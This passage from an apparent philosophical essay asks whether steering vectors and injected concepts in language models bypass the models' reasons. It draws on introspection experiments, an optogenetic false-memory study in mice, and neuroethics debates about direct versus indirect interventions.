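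In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026), Hahami, Sinha and Jain asked a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, about injected thoughts and about plain facts, such as whether humans can breathe underwater. Injecting a concept raised the score of "yes" relative to "no" as much for the facts as for the thoughts, so the increase was not evidence that the model had detected the injection. They add that larger models may behave differently.

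Lindsey had already tried unrelated questions with Opus 4.1, and injection did not make it say "yes" more often. But "Can humans breathe underwater?" is easy to answer, and a bias toward "yes" might appear only on stranger questions. Lederman and Mahowald therefore kept the story about the experimenter and changed the question. At one layer and strength where Qwen did well, it said in 29% of trials that the researcher had given it the feeling of having hands. In 16.3% of coherent answers, it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many other layers, it was as likely to say that *another* model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself.

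Part of the measured detection rate, and perhaps all of it at some layers, is therefore a bias toward answering "yes". Lederman and Mahowald still think there is a real effect, because at the better layers the model said "yes" more often about its own injected thoughts than about hands or cows. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found a similar mixture. Their injections hardly affected answers to clear factual questions, but raised the probability of "yes" by up to 25.8 points for questions that often confuse the model, such as whether snakes have eyelids. For questions about injection, the probability rose by up to 39.1 points.

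Macar and colleagues offer a more mathematical argument that injection doesn't simply push the model toward "yes". If it did, the model would say "yes" to an injected vector v whenever w·v exceeded some threshold t, where w is the direction that favours "yes". The model says "no" when v is zero, so t can't be negative. Then v and −v couldn't both produce "yes", because w·v and −(w·v) can't both be positive. Macar and colleagues took 1,000 pairs of concepts that Gemma readily detects and injected the difference between the two vectors in each direction. In 23.3% of the pairs, the model reported a thought for both directions.

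That rules out a push along a single direction, but not a more complicated bias in which any large disturbance makes the model less likely to say "no". The gates the paper identifies work rather like this. The answer is informative because the model reliably says "no" when nothing has been injected. Before any training as an assistant, Gemma claims to detect a thought in about 42% of trials, with or without an injection. OLMo, a model whose developers publish every stage of its training, began to answer differently on trials with and without an injection only after it was trained to prefer better answers over worse ones.

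Other researchers ask the model *where* the concept was injected, so a general preference for "yes" cannot explain its answers. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (Jiahong Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) injected a concept at one of ten marked tokens, or at none, and let the model answer with a label or "none". Gemma-3-12B chose the right token 66% of the time on average, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten. With random vectors of the same size, accuracy was below chance.

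However, locating an injection may not require much insight. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (November 2026), Rubin, Timmel and colleagues injected a vector into one of nine sentences and trained a simple classifier to identify that sentence from the activations at the end of the prompt. Early in the training of OLMo 3 32B, the classifier was right 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were at chance. By the end of training, the model was right 89.6% of the time. The classifier beat chance even on networks with random weights. An injection leaves a trace that is easy to detect, so a model could learn to report it without any wider access to its own workings.

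### An injected thought or just something odd?

A model that correctly detects something unusual may not represent it as an injected thought. In Lindsey's test, "someone has changed my activations" and "something here is odd" are true on exactly the same trials. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, separated the two claims by adding a third kind of trial, in which they left the activations alone but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B often called these trials injections too. Even when given "the text was manipulated" as a separate answer, the models could not reliably tell manipulated prompts from injections.

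Pearson-Vogel and colleagues similarly found that their model did about as well when they falsely told it they had retrained its weights. It did better when they asked only whether some concept seemed especially prominent, reaching 84% accuracy after a page of meaningless filler text. The models seem to detect that a concept is out of place and adopt whatever explanation the prompt suggests.

Singh and colleagues conclude that nobody has yet shown introspection in a strong sense, which would require the model to represent its own states *as* its states. A program could print "my activations were altered" whenever a number passed a threshold, and it would always be right without monitoring itself in any interesting way. Jiahong Zou and colleagues disagree with this standard and count detecting an internal change as a form of introspection if the report depends on that change, does not rely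 on the model's own output, and isn't a direct translation of the injected content.

For availability, whether the model can distinguish injected content from what it has been told or shown matters more than the dispute about the word "introspection". A model that mistakes an injected concept for something it saw has no reason to ask whether the thought is a good one. Gemma-3-27B often fails to make this distinction. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues gave it a blank grey image, told it that an injected thought is separate from the image, and asked what it saw and what it thought. At a low strength, it never reported seeing the injected object. At twice that strength, it did so in 22.7% of trials, and at four times the low strength, in 51%. With a vector injected at the image itself, it described pizzas in a photograph of a zebra.

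Gemma also mistook its associations with pictures for injected thoughts. After the researchers reworded the prompt, it reported an injected thought for 93% of the pictures it saw, even though nothing had been injected. The thoughts it reported were related to the picture, such as "temptation" for an apple and "loyalty" for a dog. Showing an unrelated object during a real injection cut the rate of correct reports from 34.7% to 2.7%. A model may therefore rarely notice an injected concept as a thought during an ordinary task, which gives it much more to attend to than a blank image.

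### Disowning a thought

Some people with schizophrenia report that thoughts in their minds belong to somebody else, a symptom psychiatrists call thought insertion. In their book *When Self-Consciousness Breaks*, the philosophers G. Lynn Stephens and George Graham argue that these patients deny thinking the thought but accept that it occurs in their own minds, rather than mistaking it for a voice or placing it outside their heads. A person can therefore be aware of a thought without regarding themselves as its author.

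Lindsey's prompt invites the model to disown a thought in much the same way. However, a patient can usually say exactly what the foreign thought is, while a model often detects something foreign and then guesses "apple". The patient is also wrong about where the thought came from, whereas a model that reports a real injection is right, though it was told beforehand that injections may happen.

A model may disown a thought and still be affected by it. It can't reject a lone concept such as "ocean" as false, but it could decide that oceans are irrelevant and write about something else. Joshua Fonseca Rivera and David Africa trained models to detect steering, with up to 95.5% accuracy according to Macar and colleagues. Jiahong Zou and colleagues report that the models in this work did not necessarily resist steering when they detected it. Such a model is like Tom on the footbridge, who can blame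 the pill and still be nervous. In Lindsey's bread experiment, the injection led the model to claim a word that someone else had written, which is the opposite of the patient's error.

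## Does steering bypass reasons when the vector carries meaning?

If a model can't tell an injected concept from something it has read, it has little chance to reject the concept. Critics of moral enhancement similarly object that drugs change people without giving them anything to accept or reject. Unlike a drug such as citalopram, however, a vector for "ocean" apparently carries meaning.

There are three possible responses. Perhaps steering always bypasses reasons, because a vector's meaning makes no difference to how it enters the model. Perhaps some vectors don't bypass reasons, because the model uses their content as it would use a sentence in its prompt. Or perhaps "bypass" is too coarse a word, and we should ask separately whether a change bypasses reasons in how it enters the model, in what it targets, or in what it produces.

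### A memory made with light

An experiment on mice shows that a brain, like a language model, can receive content in this way. In *Creating a False Memory in the Hippocampus*, Ramirez, Liu and colleagues (2013) gave mice a fear of a place where nothing bad had happened to them.

The experimenters used genetically engineered mice and a virus to make neurons that were active during a chosen period produce a light-sensitive protein. A drug in the food prevented this labelling, so it started when they withdrew the drug and stopped when they restored it. The mice first explored box A without the drug, which labelled the neurons active there in the dentate gyrus, part of the hippocampus. The next day, back on the drug, the mice received foot shocks in a different box, B, while light from an implanted fibre reactivated the neurons labelled in box A.

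The experimenters then measured how much the mice froze, which is a sign of fear. Eight mice froze well above the background level in box A, where they had never received a shock, but not in a new box, C. Six control mice that lacked the light-sensitive protein went through the same procedure and did not show the effect.

Box A was familiar and box C was new, which might have affected the result. In a second experiment, the mice therefore visited both boxes before the shocks, and the light again reactivated only the neurons from A. The 11 experimental mice still froze in A and not in C. Two control groups did not show this pattern. One had 12 mice that lacked the light-sensitive protein, and the other had nine mice that had the protein but received no light during the shocks. When the experimenters labelled the neurons from C instead, another group froze in C and not in A.

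These results pass the test of specificity, because a drug that made the mice anxious should have made them freeze in both boxes. The fear also affected where the mice chose to go. In another experiment, researchers labelled the neurons that were active while the mice were in one of two chambers, and later let the mice choose between the chambers. Mice with the light-sensitive protein preferred the other chamber, while the controls divided their time equally.

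The same procedure failed in CA1, another part of the hippocampus, where the groups of neurons active in boxes A and C overlapped by about 30%, compared with about 1% in the dentate gyrus. Ramirez and colleagues suggest that memories in CA1 may depend more on when neurons are active than on which ones are. If so, activating the right neurons there would not specify a place. Similarly, the vectors for Kantian and utilitarian ethics had too much in common to supply either theory.

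The light supplied only part of the false memory. Ramirez and colleagues propose that it made the mice recall box A, and that the mice then associated that box with a real shock. The light therefore resembles an injected concept, which is not a claim until something else is added to it. It is uncertain whether the mice think box A is dangerous, since a simple association could produce freezing and avoidance. But the content of the memory is specific enough to be wrong about a particular box.

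### The case for keeping the word

Suppose a woman received, in a similar way, a false memory of a dog biting her when she was three. She now crosses the road to avoid dogs, and she can explain why. This change in her behavior is reason-mediated, because she draws a sensible conclusion from the memory. But nothing she knew supported the memory itself. An intervention can therefore bypass reasons when it creates a state and still lead to behavior the person has a reason for.

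A liar could give her the same belief by telling her about the dog. She could then ask whose dog it was, look for a scar or phone her mother. Even if she did none of these, she would have a claim to assess before she believed it, whereas the implanted memory would seem like something she already knew.

This is a good argument that steering bypasses reasons even when the vector has content. Ordinary perception also produces beliefs without argument, but whether we see a dog normally depends on whether one is there. The light in the experiment did not depend on whether box A was dangerous, and an experimenter's vector is the same whatever the model is reading. Bigelow and colleagues include this difference in their account, which treats text as evidence and steering as a shift in the prior.

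### Through the senses or by another route

In his comment on "Do Means Matter Morally?" (2015), the legal scholar Christoph Bublitz points out that the first effect of any intervention, even a conversation, is a physical process in the brain. Every mental state has a neural correlate, so nobody can change the mind before changing the brain. He therefore finds it confused to distinguish drugs from arguments by calling drugs more direct, as people often do.

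Drugs do not take a shorter path either. Bublitz compares a person who watches psychedelic patterns on a screen with one who swallows a pill that produces the same visions. Light from the screen starts a cascade of brain processes as soon as it hits the retina. The body has to digest and metabolise the pill before the drug can cross from the blood into the brain. By this standard, watching the screen is the more direct intervention.

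Bublitz keeps the distinction between direct and indirect interventions but defines it by how they reach the brain. Indirect interventions are stimuli that a person perceives through the outward senses, and direct ones reach the brain in some other way. He thinks this matters because people have more control over what they perceive than over direct interventions. Even when they process a sight or sound unconsciously, he suggests, the whole system has more control over the kinds of input that it evolved to handle. His later chapter, *Why Means Matter*, argues that direct interventions regularly bypass people's resistance and that the law should, with few exceptions, prohibit them when the person hasn't consented.

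Focquaert and Schermer accept most of Bublitz's criticism. They say they meant to compare how changes come about, not to separate the mind from the brain. They also accept that people can reflect on the effects of drugs and electrodes, but argue that this reflection is more likely to suffer when a change is abrupt or concealed. On their scale, drugs are more passive than cognitive behavioural therapy but potentially more active than deep brain stimulation. They agree with Bublitz that control matters morally, and they want people to be able to endorse changes to their identity before and after they happen.

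A language model's closest equivalent to outward senses is the text it reads as tokens, so a steering vector is a direct intervention by Bublitz's definition, even if it has the same content as a word. His point about evolution has a parallel in training, which gives a model extensive practice with text, including false and misleading text, but usually none with vectors added between its layers. We should therefore expect a model to handle a dubious sentence better than a dubious vector. Most models detect injected concepts poorly, which fits this expectation.

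### A prompt changes activations too

The case for exempting some vectors begins with the fact that prompts also work by changing activations. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, write the effect of an instruction as a form of steering. For each token i of an answer, they take the difference

Δᵢ = (activation with the instruction) − (activation without it)

By definition, adding Δᵢ to the activation without the instruction gives exactly the activation with it. Any two activations differ by some vector, so the formula would work equally well for a careful argument, a threat or a page of nonsense. It therefore doesn't show that prompting and steering are morally alike, just as Bublitz's remark about brains doesn't show that conversations and pills are. To compare prompting and steering usefully, we have to check whether the changes that prompts produce resemble the vectors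 that experimenters add.

To some extent, prompts change a model's activations the way steering does. Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, gave language models the same stories with different questions, such as "What topic is this text about?" and "What emotion does this text express?" They did the same with images, using models that can process them. They then looked for a single rule to convert the activations under one question into those under the other. The simplest rule adds the same vector to every activation, as ordinary steering does, and it accounted for the largest share of the change on new stories and images. Substituting the converted activation at one layer also moved the models' answers substantially towards those for the other question.

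However, adding one vector to every activation cannot rearrange the activations relative to one another. Suppose that an activation has two numbers, the first for topic and the second for emotion:

- a joyful story about work is at (0, 0)
- a sad story about work is at (0, 1)
- a joyful story about travel is at (3, 0)

The joyful work story is 1 unit from the sad work story and 3 units from the joyful travel story, so the stories group by topic. Adding (5, 5) to all three leaves these distances unchanged. To group them by emotion, the model could divide each story's first number by 3 and multiply its second by 4. The joyful work story would then be 4 units from the sad work story and 1 unit from the joyful travel story.

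In the real models, stretching separate dimensions helped, but the grouping came close to what the new question required only when the rule could also mix dimensions, making each new number a weighted sum of all the old ones. The models' answers also improved. Prompting therefore seems to combine something like a steering vector with a reorganisation that brings out the features relevant to the question.

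These were short questions about topics, emotions and numbers. When Xu and Sun tried to reproduce the effect of a request for Kantian reasoning by copying activations at the last prompt token, the model produced the right first word but not the reasoning.

Heyman and Vandeputte found another difference. When they prompted Llama-3.2-3B to be sycophantic, Δᵢ was large at some tokens and close to zero at others, but ordinary steering adds the same vector at each one. They therefore trained a method that sets the strength separately for each token:

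h ← h + αλ(h)v

Here λ(h) is a non-negative number that a small trained function computes from the current activation. The best versions outperformed existing steering methods on three benchmarks and compared well with prompting on two of them. A vector scaled this way is somewhat more like a consideration that comes to mind when it is relevant. But the method learns where to act by imitating successful prompts, and the model has still not accepted anything.

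### States that no prompt can produce

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves under practical assumptions that, with probability 1, no prompt produces exactly the activations that steering produces. This seems to count against treating steering and prompting alike.

A model with a limited context window can take only a finite number of prompts, so natural activations are isolated points in a continuous space. Adding a vector to one of these points almost never lands on another. The proof also covers difference-of-means vectors, which are harder to handle because they come from the model's own activations. Someone could choose a vector that lands on a natural point at one token, but the activations would almost surely diverge at the next.

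Mishra and colleagues tested three small models with an algorithm that recovers a prompt from its activations by trying every token in the vocabulary. The algorithm worked on natural activations but failed at the first token on steered ones. When they took the nearest token at each position instead, the result was usually the original prompt. They also put up to 64 examples of the steered behaviour in the prompt. With many examples, the model behaved more as it did under steering, but its activations moved further from the steered ones.

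Mishra and colleagues use this result against Bigelow and colleagues' unified account of prompting and steering. The result shows that the two methods can reach similar behaviour by different internal paths. But Bigelow and colleagues predict the odds of answers, and quite different activations can give the same odds.

The theorem also gives only weak support to the claim that steering bypasses reasons. It treats a state as unreachable unless some prompt produces it exactly, so it applies even to a vector too small to change a single word of the output. A state that no prompt could produce may still take part in ordinary reasoning. Shih and colleagues' edits to the phase probably created activations that no text would produce exactly, yet the model usually computed correctly from them. Similarly, the light probably did not reproduce the exact pattern of neural activity that a mouse has in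 box A, but the pattern it produced was close enough for the mouse to learn from.

How far a steered activation lies from natural ones may matter more. Shih and colleagues' function vectors were far larger than the natural change, and there was poor evidence that the model used the vectors' content. Mishra and colleagues leave near matches between steered and natural activations to future work.

### What a sentence leaves behind

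Even when a model processes injected content normally, a sentence in the prompt has an advantage over an injection because the model can still refer to it. If a later line corrects a ranger's warning about a bridge, the model can withdraw what it had inferred from the warning. When an edit makes the model treat the bridge as unsafe, there is no such warning to correct, just as the juror who started out more suspicious had no testimony to reject. A direct statement that the bridge is safe might still help.

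The model can also cite a sentence, and a user can dispute it. In Tak and colleagues' gambling task, the prompted model could cite the request to show fear as its reason for declining, but the steered model had no such request to cite.

This advantage is limited. A sentence can influence a model without the model citing it, and some prompts contain nothing to dispute. A page of gloomy poems, for example, might make the next answer gloomier without making any claim about its subject. An experimenter can also tell the model which vector is active. The model could then try to discount the vector's effect, as Tom discounts his anxiety when he remembers the pill. This information would explain why the model was leaning one way, but would not give it a reason to lean that way.

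### Levy's parity principle

The philosopher Neil Levy states in *Cognitive Enhancement* (2016) that the means of changing a mind are morally irrelevant, and that what matters is how the change affects the agent. He defends this parity principle against Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel by arguing that influences people process psychologically can be just as destructive of control. He adds that, for the foreseeable future, indirect interventions threaten our autonomy more often and more deeply than direct ones.

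One of Levy's arguments uses the extended mind thesis, which holds that some mental states extend beyond the skull. The standard example is Otto, a man with a memory impairment who uses a notebook to record where he needs to go. If the notebook is part of Otto's mind, someone who alters a page alters his mind. In *Rethinking neuroethics in the light of the extended mind thesis*, Levy concludes that an intervention is not especially problematic just because it is inside the brain.

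Danaher, in *Why Internal Moral Enhancement Might Be Politically Better than External Moral Enhancement*, reports the objection that Otto's notebook keeps the same information until somebody changes it, whereas a memory in the brain is closely connected with how a person perceives, wants and plans. Altering the memory could therefore have wider effects. A prompt resembles the notebook in that its wording stays the same, while a vector acts on a state that many later computations use.

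Danaher also describes a weaker version of Levy's principle that does not depend on the extended mind thesis. A reason to object to changing someone's brain counts equally against changing their surroundings, to the extent that it applies there too. This version is more useful for steering. If a sadness vector is objectionable because it makes an answer gloomier without offering anything to assess, the same objection applies to the gloomy poems.

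An indirect intervention can also bypass reasoning. Danaher imagines legislators wearing bracelets that shock them into voting the morally right way. Bublitz would call the shocks indirect because they reach the legislators through their senses, but they don't help anyone understand the bill. A drug that increased the legislators' empathy during a debate on social justice might help them notice issues they had missed. Danaher expects that devices which recommend and reward good behaviour will often bypass reasoning more than drugs do, though he presents this as a bet on how the technologies will develop.

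Levy is right that the route an influence takes does not settle whether it is objectionable, and the bracelet is a clear example. But the route can still be evidence of how much control the agent has. Levy denies that it is even a useful rule of thumb for people, because advertising and propaganda often work through the senses. The route may be a better guide for today's language models, which can reread a misleading sentence but often fail to detect an injected vector.

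### Scoring the three senses

The three senses of bypassing correspond to some of the features of a change that matter under the weak parity principle. In the table, "yes" means that the change bypasses reasons in that sense. The scores are judgements, and some are disputable.

| Change | At entry | In its target | In its result |
|---|---|---|---|
| An open argument | No | No | Usually not |
| A mood drug | Yes | Mostly | Depends on the dose |
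| The false memory | Yes | No | Probably not |
| A claim in a prompt | No | No | Usually not |
| An edited state | Yes | No | Partly |
| A concept vector | Yes | Partly | Depends on the strength |
| A tone vector | Yes | Mostly | Depends on the strength |

The answer for an edited state at entry is "yes" even though the model can use the edited value as a premise, because a premise doesn't support itself. Once Claude treats the animal that spins webs as an ant, it has a reason to answer that the animal has six legs. But the swap gave it no reason to think the animal was an ant, and the prompt gave it a good reason to think otherwise.

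A claim in a prompt scores "no" at entry, even if it is false and unsupported, because the model can consider the fact that someone made the claim and can decide that this person is unreliable. The gloomy poems would score "yes", so a single row for prompts would be misleading, as would a single row for vectors.

Ramirez and colleagues did not test whether the fear would fade if the mice spent many safe hours in box A, so it is uncertain whether the false memory would respond to new evidence. Some indirect evidence suggests that it would. Mice that received light during the shocks later froze less in box B, where the shocks had really happened, than mice that received no light. The two places seem to have competed for the association with the shock, as a standard theory of learning predicts for two ordinary cues. If the false memory forms in the same way as ordinary memories, it may well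 also change with new evidence as they do.

Editing the model's state in Shih and colleagues' experiment partly bypassed reasons. The model's next step still depended on the next move, as good reasoning requires. But the model usually worked from the edited phase, even though the visible record still showed the original one and so gave evidence that the edited value was wrong.

The target of a concept vector is hard to score because a concept such as "ocean" has content but is not a claim that evidence could correct. Tone vectors usually offer even less to correct. But Zhou's fear vector seems to have made a model describe earthquake damage as worse than it was, and a closer look at the photographs could correct that description, so the cell is marked "mostly".

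The last column depends on strength because the same vector can have quite different effects at different strengths. The fear vector in the gambling task left the model sensitive to the odds, whereas Lindsey's strongest injections left Claude unable to answer the question. A mood drug has a similar range of effects, from slightly changing a person's outlook to leaving them unable to follow an argument.

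Every intervention that avoids the ordinary channel scores "yes" at entry. Steering therefore bypasses reasons in this sense, whatever the vector means, but this sense does not distinguish an edited premise from a cheerful tone. People who want to exempt some vectors are responding to real differences in the other two columns. The two sides appear to disagree more than they do because they use one word for all three senses.

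### Persuading an agent or replacing it

The distinction between the senses also affects an objection about identity. Suppose an argument persuades a woman to stop eating meat. She changes her mind because of something she already cared about, such as suffering. If a drug gave her the same conviction overnight, one might object that it had replaced her with someone who shared the values of whoever chose the drug, rather than persuading her.

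A drug that bypasses a person's reasons when it first takes effect has not persuaded her, but this alone does not show that it has replaced her. James's drug gives him no argument against his racial aversion, but removing the aversion brings his conduct closer to values he already has. To support the claim that a drug replaced someone, we also need to know which attitudes changed and whether the person can still judge the change by her earlier values.

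In *A Clockwork Orange*, a treatment restricts what the violent Alex can do by making him nauseous whenever he begins to form an intention to hurt someone. *Moral Bio-Enhancement, Freedom, Value, And The Parity Principle* contrasts this with an invented treatment that restricts what he can choose, by changing his emotions so that he never decides to be violent. The objection about replacement hardly applies to the treatment in the novel, because Alex still wants violence and resents being unable to commit it. It is much more serious for the invented treatment, since he may not miss his old motives at all.

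An edited premise is unlikely to replace an agent in this way. A model that mistakes a spider for an ant has a false belief about an animal, but its aims need not have changed. If someone did the same to a person, we would more naturally call it deception than replacement. There are exceptions, such as a false memory of a solemn promise, which could lead someone to reorganise her whole life. Even then, she would be acting on her old view that people should keep promises.

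Vectors for traits and tones are more open to the objection because they can change how a model evaluates the same facts. The "evil" vector that lowered the marks for school essays gave the model no new information about the essays. But ordinary steering is temporary and leaves the model's weights unchanged. Bublitz makes a similar point about treatments for people, noting that doctors can turn off deep brain stimulation within minutes, whereas a patient can't undo the effects of psychotherapy. A temporary vector overrides a model's usual dispositions rather than replacing them, though this difference would matter much less if a developer left the vector on permanently.

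Focquaert and Schermer's requirement of endorsement before and after a change could help to distinguish the cases, but endorsement afterwards is weak evidence when the change might have produced it. The patient with Parkinson's disease denied having changed while his brain stimulation was on. Experimenters could explain a vector's effects to an unsteered model and ask whether they fit its stated values, then ask again with the vector active. If only the steered model approved, its approval would be weak evidence.

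Even if steering does not replace the model, a steered act might still not be the model's own. *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* (2025) argues that when one agent directly manipulates another, the resulting behaviour is not an exercise of the second agent's intentional agency, because the causal chain runs through the manipulator. Davidson's climber raises a related problem, because his thought causes his hand to open in the wrong way. The argument is plausible for Claude's remarks about the Golden Gate Bridge, since Anthropic's researchers kept the concept active at every word. It is less convincing for the mice that avoided a chamber the next day, when the light was off and the fear had become part of their memory.
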